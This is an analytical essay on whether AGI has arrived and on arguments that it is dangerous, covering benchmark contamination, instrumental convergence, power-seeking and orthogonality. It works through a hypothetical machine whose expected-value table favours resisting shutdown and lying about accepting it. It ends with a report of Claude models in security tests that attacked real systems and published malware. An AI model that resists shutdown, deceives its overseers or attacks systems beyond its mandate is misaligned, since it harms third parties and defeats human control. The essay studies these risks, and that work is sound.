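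OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model failed to solve consistently. Landgrebe and Smith report that 59.4% of these had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions, and that some tests rejected working solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Rejecting working solutions lowers a model's score, while memorization raises it, so the score was unreliable but not necessarily too high.

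A later benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, includes private code that developers could not have trained on. When it appeared, leading models scored about 23% on it, while comparable models scored more than 70% on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the new problems were also longer and harder, so contamination accounts for only part of the difference.

Contamination is difficult to rule out. Landgrebe and Smith cite a study in which researchers hid a wrong option in multiple-choice questions, and some commercial models could guess it. This is hard to explain unless the questions were in their training data. A review of 55 studies found no method of detecting contamination that works reliably in all cases.

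A score can mislead even when nobody has leaked the answers. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. If a company tests ten equally good versions, and chance typically moves each score up or down by 10 points, the best score will be about 15 points too high.

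Landgrebe and Smith accept that a faulty benchmark does not show that the ability is missing. But they expect machines to fail on tests that are continually renewed and hard to optimise for, and some evidence counts against this. ARC Prize does not publish the games it used for Astra's official score. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's training data ended. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was also new, and thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude has since helped cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

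These results rule out copying the answers, but Goodhart's law also applies to practice on similar problems. ARC Prize publishes 25 games in the same format as the hidden ones, and developers had a strong incentive to score well. A student who works through old exam papers hasn't cheated, but may know less about the subject than the mark suggests. The best protection is to look at work that nobody designed as a test. OpenAI's figures show that models are useful and improving at such work, but much less reliable than on tests.

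### The case that AGI is already here

Some researchers think this evidence is more than enough to show that AGI exists. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026), Chen, Belkin and two colleagues argued that current language models are already AGIs by any reasonable standard. The four work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science.

They start from the common idea that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They then remove requirements that no individual person meets. Nobody is perfect or has mastered every field, so a machine need not be or do so either. It also does not have to work like a human brain or exceed human ability. In an account from the University of California, Johnson describes the three tiers of evidence they use:

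1. At the Turing-test level, a system can hold an adequate conversation and has basic literacy. In one such test in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.
2. At the expert level, it wins gold medals in olympiads, solves doctoral-level problems in several fields, and is competent at practical and creative reasoning.
3. At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific discoveries.

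Chen and colleagues think the models of early 2026 had reached the first two tiers. They do not require the third, since hardly any humans reach it. No single test is decisive, but they argue that we judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and should judge machines the same way. They reason by abduction that the models have general intelligence, because it best explains so much competent behaviour.

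Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes Chen and colleagues' replies to several objections. To critics who complain that models act only when prompted, they reply that they would still call the Oracle of Delphi intelligent if it answered any question correctly but only when asked. To those who think intelligence requires a body, they point out that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They also argue that even if models need far more data than children do, they need not be less intelligent, because a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who took a year.

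They answer the objection that models lack an inner model of the world by saying that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if things were different. Ali Hasan, commenting on Daily Nous, points out that this conflicts with Searle's Chinese Room argument, which they do not address. The conflict matters if general intelligence requires understanding, but matters less if the question is whether a system can do the tasks.

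### Is the comparison with people fair?

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in another comment there, accepts that we infer intelligence from behaviour but argues that the inference must consider everything we know. Most of us can recognise fruit in a shop at a glance, but if we learned that many people had been making convincing imitations, we would be right to look more closely. He also appeals to a giant lookup table like Block's.

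No real system could be such a table, but Maudlin's point about background knowledge is good. Developers trained these models on vast amounts of human conversation, so conversation is weaker evidence of general intelligence in a model than in a stranger on a train. Success in a new game is stronger evidence, because imitating people's past words explains it much less well.

Vannacci (2026) makes a more sweeping objection in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*. Chen and colleagues treat people and models as black boxes and compare their outputs. Vannacci calls this symmetry fictitious, because engineers built the models and know that they work by statistical prediction of tokens. Vannacci argues that this mechanism is enough to explain what the models do, so there is no need to suppose that they are intelligent. On this view, establishing AGI would require behaviour that the mechanism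 could not fully explain.

This sets a standard that nothing physical could meet. People would still be intelligent even if neuroscientists explained everything they do in terms of nerve cells. "Token prediction" also explains little by itself, because it describes a model that gets a sum right as well as one that gets it wrong. To understand the difference, researchers have to find out what the network computes. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* article with three others, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". Vannacci's objection resembles Feser's argument that computers only mimic intelligence, but Vannacci allows that AGI may be possible.

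Other critics think the authors changed their definition partway through. Daniel Story, also on Daily Nous, notes that they define AGI by comparison with human abilities but then dismiss the demand for a body as biased towards humans. If controlling one's movements counts as a cognitive ability, the models fail, as the washing machine example shows. If it doesn't, "almost all cognitive tasks" covers less than it seems to. Hawking is also a poor comparison, since he had learned about the world through a body that could move.

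Will Conner, another commenter, suggests that general intelligence requires forming new goals in new situations and adapting how one pursues them. He doesn't think the example of the Oracle of Delphi answers this point. ARC-AGI-3 has since provided some relevant evidence, because Astra had to discover each game's goal. But it did so only because someone had set it to play, and choosing what to work on is a large part of many jobs.

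The chess comparison is weaker still. Two players of equal strength are equally good at chess, but Chollet disputes that this makes them equally intelligent. GPT-5.5, a later model than any that could have been assessed in February, scored below 1% on games that ordinary people learn in minutes. Poor memory in the standard harness probably explains part of that score, but the result still suggests that February was early to claim human-like flexibility. Astra's results make the claim much more plausible now.

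*Turing cycles*, a reply on a philosophy blog, casts doubt on whether the question has one answer. It describes human-level intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so a system may have it in one sense and lack it in another. This description fits the evidence well, but the question is still useful because each definition of AGI picks out some of those abilities, and researchers can check for them.

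### The claims of September 2026

Brockman described the release of Astra as the beginning of "the AGI era". Earlier in the year, he had estimated that OpenAI was 70 to 80% of the way to AGI. Huang had declared AGI achieved months before his September announcement, using a very modest definition. R&D World reports that he meant an agent that could create an app worth a billion dollars, even if it soon faded. He said 100,000 such agents would have no chance of building NVIDIA. Both men had a commercial interest, since OpenAI sells Astra and NVIDIA sells the chips that such models run on.

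The AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed. It found good evidence on some, including ARC-AGI-3 and a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which Astra scored 97.6%. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer. For Turing's imitation game, the only evidence came from earlier GPT models. Nobody had tested Astra directly on some other abilities, such as those needed for the coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Later models had trouble with dishes, which suggests this test would be difficult.

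The AGI Society also warns against crediting one system with the achievements of several. Within days of these claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra formalised and checked it.

Marcus answered Huang with a list of ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had drawn up for a bet. They agreed that a system able to do eight would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, mastering a new video game within hours, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and turning written proofs into a form a computer can check. Others are much harder, such as writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize or making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize with little human help.

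Models can now complete the proofs on the list and probably the video game. Prize-winning books look much further away, and thezvi, who follows AI closely, calls the models "remarkably bad" at writing. The list is a useful corrective to single scores because its tasks have so little in common. But several are beyond most people, so failing them would not show that a system falls short of ordinary human breadth.

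Whether any current system is an AGI therefore depends on the definition, but the definitions are less evenly split than the disagreement suggests. Those that require a system to work independently, act in the physical world or keep learning mostly exclude current models, while the most favourable one focuses on what models can do when asked.

| Definition or criterion | Most relevant evidence | Is a current system an AGI? |
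|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Strong results in unfamiliar games, but nobody can calculate the full score | No threshold to apply |
| Chollet | Fewer actions than people in new games, after vastly more training | Not shown |
| OpenAI's charter | Agents finish under half of OpenAI's two- to four-hour research tasks alone, and models controlling a robot fail at housework | No |
| Levels of AGI ("Competent") | Expert results in mathematics and coding, but worse than people at judging arguments | Arguable |
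| Hendrycks and colleagues | GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, and saved notes only partly replace them | Probably not |
| Bennett | Models can experiment within a game, but people supply their overall aims | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Fluent conversation and expert performance in several fields | Yes |
| Marcus and Brundage | Some of the ten tasks done, but not clearly eight | Not shown |

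## How do arguments that AGI is dangerous depend on claims about reasoning?

Most people who think AGI would be dangerous assume it would be very good at working out how to reach its goals. Some critics answer that a machine able to reason that well would also see why it should not harm us. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract arguments about AI from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. On whether AI threatens humanity's survival, optimists and pessimists disagreed mostly about forecasts and about what causes what, and seldom about what AI can do today.

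Writing out the premises makes it easier to see where people disagree. In the three arguments below, (R) marks each premise about reasoning.

### Humans and gorillas

Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends more on what people do than on what gorillas do. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warns that we could end up in a similar position. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the "gorilla problem" in *Human Compatible* (2019). The argument runs roughly as follows:

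1. Humans control the fate of gorillas.
2. Humans have this control because they are more intelligent. (R)
3. People could build machines that are more intelligent than humans. (R)
4. A large enough advantage in intelligence would give machines similar control over humans. (R)
5. So machines could come to control the fate of humans.

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) sets out the usual case for premise 2 before criticising it. Most species suit one kind of habitat, whereas people use clothing, shelter and farming to live almost anywhere. They can do this because their intelligence is not limited to one kind of problem.

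But individual intelligence doesn't explain the timing. By Klotz's figures, *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, but the population was perhaps a few hundred thousand 70,000 years ago and is more than eight billion now. Nobody thinks individuals have become thousands of times cleverer. Instead, people inherited more techniques and worked together in larger numbers, as Henrich's account of culture would predict, and a lone person without tools or training has little control over a gorilla.

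If that is right, premise 2 should include culture and cooperation as well as reasoning, and a machine that was only cleverer than any individual might not gain control of anything. The usual reply is that machines could be better than people at learning from each other. A person takes years to learn a skill from someone else, but a computer can copy a trained network exactly, so every copy starts with everything the original learned. Copies can also pool what they learn separately. Developers already do something like this when they train one network on thousands of chips, giving each chip different examples and combining the resulting adjustments.

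This is a good reply, but copies don't automatically cooperate. Two copies of a model working for rival bidders on the same contract have opposing aims. Current models also keep little of what they learn on the job unless someone saves their notes or retrains them.

Premise 4 has another weakness. People can design machines, test them beforehand and decide what to give them access to, whereas gorillas did none of this with humans. The comparison therefore holds only if the machines' advantage is large enough to overcome the advantage this gives us.

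Klotz's own objection is that intelligence is unproven as a way to survive. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without it, about 1,500 times as long as humans have, while humans already have the means to destroy themselves. This objection concerns survival rather than control, since horseshoe crabs may well outlast us even though people now catch them for bait and for a substance in their blood. Klotz also argues that even an AGI whose goals suited us would inherit the tendency of intelligent species to endanger themselves, which would make AGI risky for a different reason.

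### The intelligence explosion

The gorilla argument does not establish that machines would ever have a large enough advantage. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good gave a reason to expect one:

1. People will build a machine that far surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity. (R)
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity. (R)
3. So that machine could design a better machine than people can, and the better machine could design one that is better still. (R)
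4. Improvements will not become harder to find faster than the machines become better at finding them.
5. So machine intelligence will grow rapidly and leave human intelligence far behind.

Good thought there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and left premise 4 unstated. The philosopher David Chalmers stated it in *The Singularity* (2010) as an assumption that an increase in intelligence brings a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, scores starting at 100 rise to 110, 121 and 133, and the increases keep growing. If each gain is only half the previous one (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), the scores level off at about 121. Chalmers also allowed that war, disaster or a decision to stop could interrupt the process.

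The philosopher David Thorstad disputes premise 4 in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that good ideas get harder to find. Chipmakers doubled chip density repeatedly for decades, but by one estimate each doubling came to need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Better inputs can also bring shrinking returns. Exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady improvement in tasks such as chess. The slowest part of a process also limits its overall speed. If experiments take a fifth of a project's time and nobody can speed them up, making everything else instant makes the project only five times faster.

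None of this shows that progress must slow down, because machines could also do far more research. Suppose each generation of machines works twice as fast as the last, but each improvement takes one and a half times as much work as the one before. Each step then takes three quarters as long as the previous one, so if the first takes 12 months, the second takes 9. If each improvement instead takes three times as much work, the second step takes 18 months and the third 27. The dispute is about how quickly the machines speed up and how quickly the work grows, and nobody can settle that by thinking about what intelligence is.

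### Evidence from inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. They estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined index of benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

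METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's finding that models help mainly by assisting human researchers, with some signs that they will soon do more alone. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who says that by METR's account AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training without people.

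Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If they were right, most of the gain did not carry through from individual researchers to the finished model, as Thorstad's point about the slowest part would predict. But the figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and people may overestimate how much help they get. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, though it changed its mind about them several times during the assessment.

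Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low. METR also thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

thezvi thinks that a naive extrapolation puts models that improve themselves without human help less than a year away. One doubling in the rate of progress is weak support for that, since an explosion requires the rate to keep rising, and the index measures only well-specified tasks. The result does count against any confident claim that diminishing returns have already taken over.

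It also weakens one sceptical reply to Good, which rejects his first premise on the grounds that machines only imitate reasoning. If an imitation can speed up the design of better models, as METR's evidence suggests it already does, then an intelligence explosion requires machines that are good at research, whether or not we call what they do reasoning.

### One goal and the means to it

Being in a machine's power would be harmless if its goals suited us. Some people hunt gorillas and others protect them. The third argument gives a reason to expect trouble:

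1. People will build an agent far better than they are at working out how to achieve goals. (R)
2. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so this agent's final goal may conflict with human welfare. (R)
3. For most final goals, it helps to survive, gain resources and keep the goal unchanged.
4. The agent will work this out and act on it, on a scale that takes control away from people. (R)
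5. People will not be able to outwit it. (R)
6. So humanity could permanently lose control of its future.

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Bostrom calls the first half of premise 2 the orthogonality thesis, because intelligence and final goals would vary independently, like the two axes of a graph. His instrumental convergence thesis combines premise 3 with the claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such means. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) concludes that a system will not develop good goals just by getting smarter.

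Suppose a machine's only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. It calculates a trillion digits a year and would last ten years, but its operators plan to switch it off after one. It could take over other computers and work ten times as fast. It estimates that it has a 50% chance of preventing the shutdown, and expects the operators to switch it off at once if it tries and fails.

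| Plan | Expected digits |
|---|---|
| Let the operators change its goal to something more useful | 0 |
| Calculate for a year, then accept shutdown | 1 trillion |
| Try to prevent the shutdown | 50% × 10 years × 1 trillion = 5 trillion |
| Take over other computers, then accept shutdown after a year | 10 trillion |
| Take over other computers and try to prevent the shutdown | 50% × 10 years × 10 trillion = 50 trillion |

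The last plan is the best, although neither computers nor survival is part of the goal and the machine is not hostile to its operators. The plans would rank in much the same order if the goal were to count grains of sand or make paperclips instead of calculating digits of pi.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power would help with many goals, but argues that Premise 4 requires a much stronger claim, that agents would want power enough to permanently disempower humanity to get it. He would find extra money useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

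Suppose the pi machine's designers add a second goal that makes resisting shutdown as bad as losing 100 trillion digits. The last plan then scores 50 − 100 = −50 trillion, and the machine does best by taking over other computers but accepting shutdown. This is safer, but the penalty stops working if the machine can gain enough digits by resisting. If it could work 1,000 times as fast instead of ten, accepting shutdown would bring 1,000 trillion digits, while resisting would bring an expected 5,000 trillion minus the penalty of 100 trillion, so it would resist. Thorstad calls this kind of misalignment "rapid swamping", in which an achievable amount of one goal outweighs everything else.

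Thorstad doubts that developers will build machines with goals this badly wrong. Training does go wrong in small ways. An agent rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head, and one that had learned to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests. But these were simple systems, and Thorstad thinks broader training makes such mistakes rarer. Russell imagined a machine that tries to cure cancer quickly by giving everyone tumours for its experiments. When Thorstad put this plan to OpenAI's GPT-4o, it refused and gave the obvious moral reasons.

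GPT-4o's answer is good evidence against the idea that a capable machine would misread an instruction by taking it too literally. It is weaker evidence about what such a machine would do, because a machine could identify people's objections to a plan and still carry it out.

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put the argument on a mathematical footing. They defined the power an agent has in a situation s as:

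Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

- γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how much the agent cares about later rewards.
- R(s) is the reward for being in s now.
- V*(s, γ) is the most reward the agent could collect from s onwards, with later rewards counting for less.
- E is the average over the different rewards that the agent might turn out to have.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that situations with more options give an agent at least as much power as situations with fewer options, under most ways of assigning rewards. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with two places where it can stay. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these three outcomes. In four of them the best outcome is in the room, so a patient agent would avoid shutdown.

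Thorstad answers with a case he calls Dreamland. The designers replace the single shut-down state with a huge number of harmless states, in which the agent counts sheep in slightly different ways and can never leave. If we count options as before, most agents would now choose Dreamland, and the danger would be easy to fix. If a sophisticated agent would instead treat these states as much the same, then the number of options is a poor guide to what agents choose.

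The more basic problem is that Turner's theorem describes most possible goals, whereas developers deliberately train systems towards a small and unusual set of them. A forum post, *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, makes a similar and fair criticism of premise 2, which people defend as a claim about what is possible and then use as a claim about what is likely. The possibility is enough to show that developers cannot rely on intelligence alone to make a machine safe. To estimate the danger, they also need evidence about how often training produces bad goals.

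### Does "intelligence" change its meaning?

Müller and Cannon (2021) think the argument fails for a more fundamental reason. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, they reduce it to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accept both, but only because "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first premise it means general intelligence, a greater version of what people have, and in the second it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to a given end. An argument whose key word changes meaning is invalid, like "Feathers are light; what is light is not dark; so feathers are not dark".

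Müller and Cannon argue that the case for danger fails whichever meaning of "intelligence" it uses throughout. AlphaGo is superhuman at finding good moves, but it is no threat because it only evaluates Go positions. To become dangerous, a Go program would have to reason about more than the game and realise something such as "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off". But a machine that can reason that broadly should also be able to realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon consider it arbitrary to allow the first thought and rule out the second.

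They compare the two kinds of intelligence to a foot soldier, who finds ways to carry out an order, and a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. If a machine has to be like the general to escape human control, it is no longer obvious that it would keep its original goal. They still accept that a purely instrumental system could do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

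### Reflecting on a goal and keeping it

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that a machine could have all of these thoughts and carry on as before. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, and says it might or might not do so often, but he denies that reflection would usually change the goal.

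Suppose something prompts the pi machine to consider whether it should protect ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of digits each would produce. Protecting ecosystems would produce fewer, so the machine keeps its goal, having considered the alternative and assessed it correctly by that standard.

Häggström describes one kind of exception, using a machine whose goal is to get paperclips. A more powerful AI that can read the machine's code threatens to destroy the machine and every paperclip it can find unless the machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the machine does so, it will get 10¹⁷ paperclips. The machine changes its goal because this will get it more paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) uses cases like this to refute a strong version of the thesis, on which almost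 any goal and level of intelligence can go together in every environment. These cases don't refute a weak version, on which almost any pair can go together in some environment.

This answers the charge that the argument is invalid. Both premises can refer to the same general reasoner, provided that reasoning about a goal does not force anyone to give it up. Häggström sees no need for two kinds of intelligence, since he can't think of any part of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal.

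The reply works best for a machine with a single final goal that settles every question. People have many conflicting aims, and they sometimes change their minds about which matters most. Häggström attributes this to confusion about what we want, and compares a machine that keeps its goal to an addict who robs his mother to buy heroin. But a machine built from a language model may be more like us than like the pi machine, because it has learned from text that expresses many conflicting aims, and nobody has written a final goal into its code. Reflection might change such a machine's goals, though not necessarily for the better, since people have reasoned their way into cruel beliefs as well as out of them.

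### Can reason correct ends?

Behind this dispute is an older one about whether we can work out what to want by reasoning. Hume argued in his *Treatise* that reason is "the slave of the passions." A sick man who learns by reasoning that his medicine is poison will stop wanting it, because he wanted it only to get well. But on Hume's view, reasoning cannot give him the desire to get well. Hume even claimed that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

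Immanuel Kant thought that reason also limits what we may do in pursuit of our ends. In an example from his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), a man who needs money promises to repay a loan, knowing that he can't. If everyone in difficulty did this, nobody would believe such promises, so he is relying on a practice that his principle would destroy. Kant concluded that a rational person can see that this is wrong, and that seeing it can be enough to motivate them not to do it.

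Suppose the pi machine promises to accept shutdown while secretly copying itself to other computers. A Kantian would call this a failure of reason, because the lie works only if agents generally tell the truth. A Humean would answer that the machine has made no error, because it needs the lie to work only once, and what would happen if everyone lied does not affect how many digits it can compute. They disagree about whether an agent that ignores what would happen if everyone lied is reasoning badly or just does not care.

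Some goals do seem irrational. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays, and so would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on a Monday. His reasoning seems faulty because he makes an arbitrary exception to something he otherwise cares about. A machine whose only goal was to compute digits of pi would not be making such an exception.

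*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) places Bostrom nearer to Hume than to Parfit and Peter Singer, who hope that the capacity for instrumental reason might lead to moral insight. But Bostrom says orthogonality does not depend on Hume's theory. Even if moral beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them. And if full rationality includes being moved by moral truths, a machine could still be superb at prediction and planning while lacking that part of rationality.

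Such a machine could be dangerous even if, as Müller and Cannon could fairly reply, it lacked general intelligence in the full sense. To escape human control, it would have to predict how people respond to promises, threats and appeals to fairness. It could do this without being moved by any of them, just as a successful fraudster can understand honesty without being honest.

### Would a superintelligence be moral?

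Another hope is that morality is out there to discover, like mathematics, and that a superintelligence would discover it. Häggström points out that this requires three separate claims, all of which philosophers dispute:

| Claim, in Häggström's terms | What could happen if it is false |
|---|---|
| Moral realism: there is an objectively true morality | The machine has nothing to discover |
| Moral cognitivism: any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is | The machine never finds out |
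| Moral internalism: any such agent that knows it will act on it | The machine finds out and doesn't care |

If all three claims are true, his argument about the pi machine fails, because the machine would have a standard other than digits. He admits that his reply to Müller and Cannon is partly circular, since it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal of any kind. He is sceptical about the three claims, but his conclusion requires only that at least one of them might be false.

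Singer thinks moral concern spread from family and tribe to strangers partly because people who have to justify themselves to others need reasons that others can accept. But people began with sympathy for at least some others and depended on their neighbours' goodwill. Bostrom notes that an artificial mind need not care about cooperation or reputation for their own sake, and a machine powerful enough to ignore our opinion would not need to justify itself to us.

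*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from values, when the two develop together. What an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence always comes with values. That seems right about animals, and something similar may be true of networks, which learn whatever increases their reward. But those values need not be kind. For example, a cuckoo chick's values, if it has any, lead it to push the other eggs out of the nest.

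Häggström also describes a middle position, which he credits to the researcher Stuart Armstrong, between the view that superintelligent machines could keep any goal and the view that reflection would lead them all to a single true morality. Reflection might instead lead them to one of a limited number of goals, depending on where they start. Developers would then have to find out which starting points lead to good goals.

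Even a perfectly moral superintelligence might not spare us. Bostrom considers the possibility that morality requires maximising pleasure. A machine that acted on this would have reason to turn all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which is unlikely to be human brains. He suggests a compromise in which the machine leaves us the Milky Way and converts the rest of the accessible universe. Müller and Cannon think it would be odd to call the end of humanity a risk if it really were the most ethical course, though most of the people killed would probably disagree.

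## Does the danger disappear if machines fall short of human reasoning?

Landgrebe and Smith subtitled their book "AI without fear". In their later article, they dismiss as hyperbole the idea that hyperintelligent systems will one day "switch off" mankind, on the grounds that AGI is impossible. The usual arguments for danger depend on a machine that can outwit us, so if no machine can even match us, there seems to be nothing to fear.

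Whether the danger disappears depends on how machines fall short. They might not understand what they are doing, might make more mistakes than people, or might be unable to do certain things at all.

### Danger without understanding

A machine could be dangerous even if Searle is right that running a program never produces understanding. For example, a program could empty your bank account without knowing what money is. Searle's Chinese Room gives the same answers as a native speaker, so his argument gives no reason to expect a machine without understanding to behave differently from one that understands.

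In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith counts a machine as planning if it behaves enough like a planner for people to predict its behavior by treating it as one, whether or not it "actually" plans. Kempt and Lavie add that a plan can get out of control without any malice or hidden aim, because a machine focused solely on its task might pursue that task regardless of the consequences. They also worry that people who think of language models as parrots will underestimate them, and so be more exposed to the risks and less interested in regulation.

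Lack of understanding could even remove a source of safety. The hope that a superintelligence would work out why it should not hurt us presumably depends on it understanding what being hurt is.

### Danger from mistakes

Small errors add up over a long plan, as in the Tower of Hanoi, so an unreliable machine is unlikely to take over the world in secret. But a plan with only a 40% chance of working has about a 92% chance of working at least once in five independent attempts. Unreliability therefore protects people only if they notice the failures and respond to them.

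Mistakes also cause harm. Landgrebe and Smith themselves complain that AI-written code too often leads to outages, citing Amazon's in March 2026, though they think such code is very useful when people review it carefully. Low reliability makes a takeover less likely but accidents more likely. The damage from accidents depends largely on what people have connected the machine to.

### Which abilities the arguments need

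A missing ability can block the arguments for a takeover completely, provided it is one that the machine would need. Carlsmith names three conditions that a system would have to meet:

| Condition | What the system does | What would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced capability | Outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power today, such as research, strategy, hacking or persuasion | An assistant about as persuasive as an average salesperson |
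| Agentic planning | Makes and carries out plans to reach objectives, using a model of the world | A thermostat, or a language model that only writes a business plan on request |
| Strategic awareness | Plans with a model good enough to work out what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people | AlphaGo, whose model covers only the Go board |

Carlsmith says a system could meet these conditions without being an AGI. It might be very bad at using a washing machine and still be better than anyone at hacking and persuasion. It also doesn't need a simple, permanent goal or the ability to retrain itself. It could consist of many smaller systems, none of which plans on its own.

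He deliberately sets the bar low, so some systems that meet it would not be very threatening. He then argues that people will have strong incentives to build such systems, that safe ones will be much harder to build than ones that look good enough to use, and that some of the unsafe ones will seek power until humanity has permanently lost its own. In April 2021 he put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%. A year later he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

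A system that lacks planning or strategic awareness can still do great damage. Carlsmith compares this to a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown, where the fallout is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. Such a system's harm is limited by the power it already has, and it will not resist when people try to stop it.

So "AGI is impossible" does not imply "no machine could take control". Landgrebe and Smith have a better argument in their reasons for thinking AGI impossible. They believe that no machine can handle situations unlike those in its training, and taking control of a society that fights back would mean handling one new situation after another. If they are right, no machine will have the strategic awareness that Carlsmith describes. But their case for this limit is not a proof, and a machine would only need to handle new situations better than its opponents, who also find them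 difficult.

### Four break-ins during tests

Anthropic (2026) assessed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. All four happened during security exercises from the same outside supplier. The instructions said the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the real internet.

Anthropic had disclosed three of these incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). At the time, it thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation, as they had repeatedly written in their chains of thought. It now regrets using what the models wrote to make such strong claims about what they believed.

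The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software in a public repository, where 15 outside computers installed it. To test whether the model could have recognised that this was real, the researchers showed separate copies of it each piece of evidence on its own. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion after only 1% of its actions, and had then explained it away.

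This was a failure to reason under the definition used here, because the model's conclusion hardly depended on the support for it. The same was true of the football fan who, whatever the evidence, would have concluded that Real Madrid lost.

The researchers then replayed the incident from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, and changed the evidence. When there were stronger signs that the target was real, the share of replays in which the model wrote that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model went ahead about 45% of the time in either case. It reliably abandoned its original route only when it read an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

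The model seems to have kept going partly because it was already under way. When the researchers reminded it which systems the exercise covered, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since then.

The other models went wrong in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was part of the exercise, partly because it had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model tested at length whether the internet was real, and decided that it was in a replica of the whole internet. It stopped its attack after recognising a real company's name, but this was partly luck. In replays from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. But when the researchers gave the model a way to end a broken exercise without penalty, it always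 did so within four turns of losing its original target.

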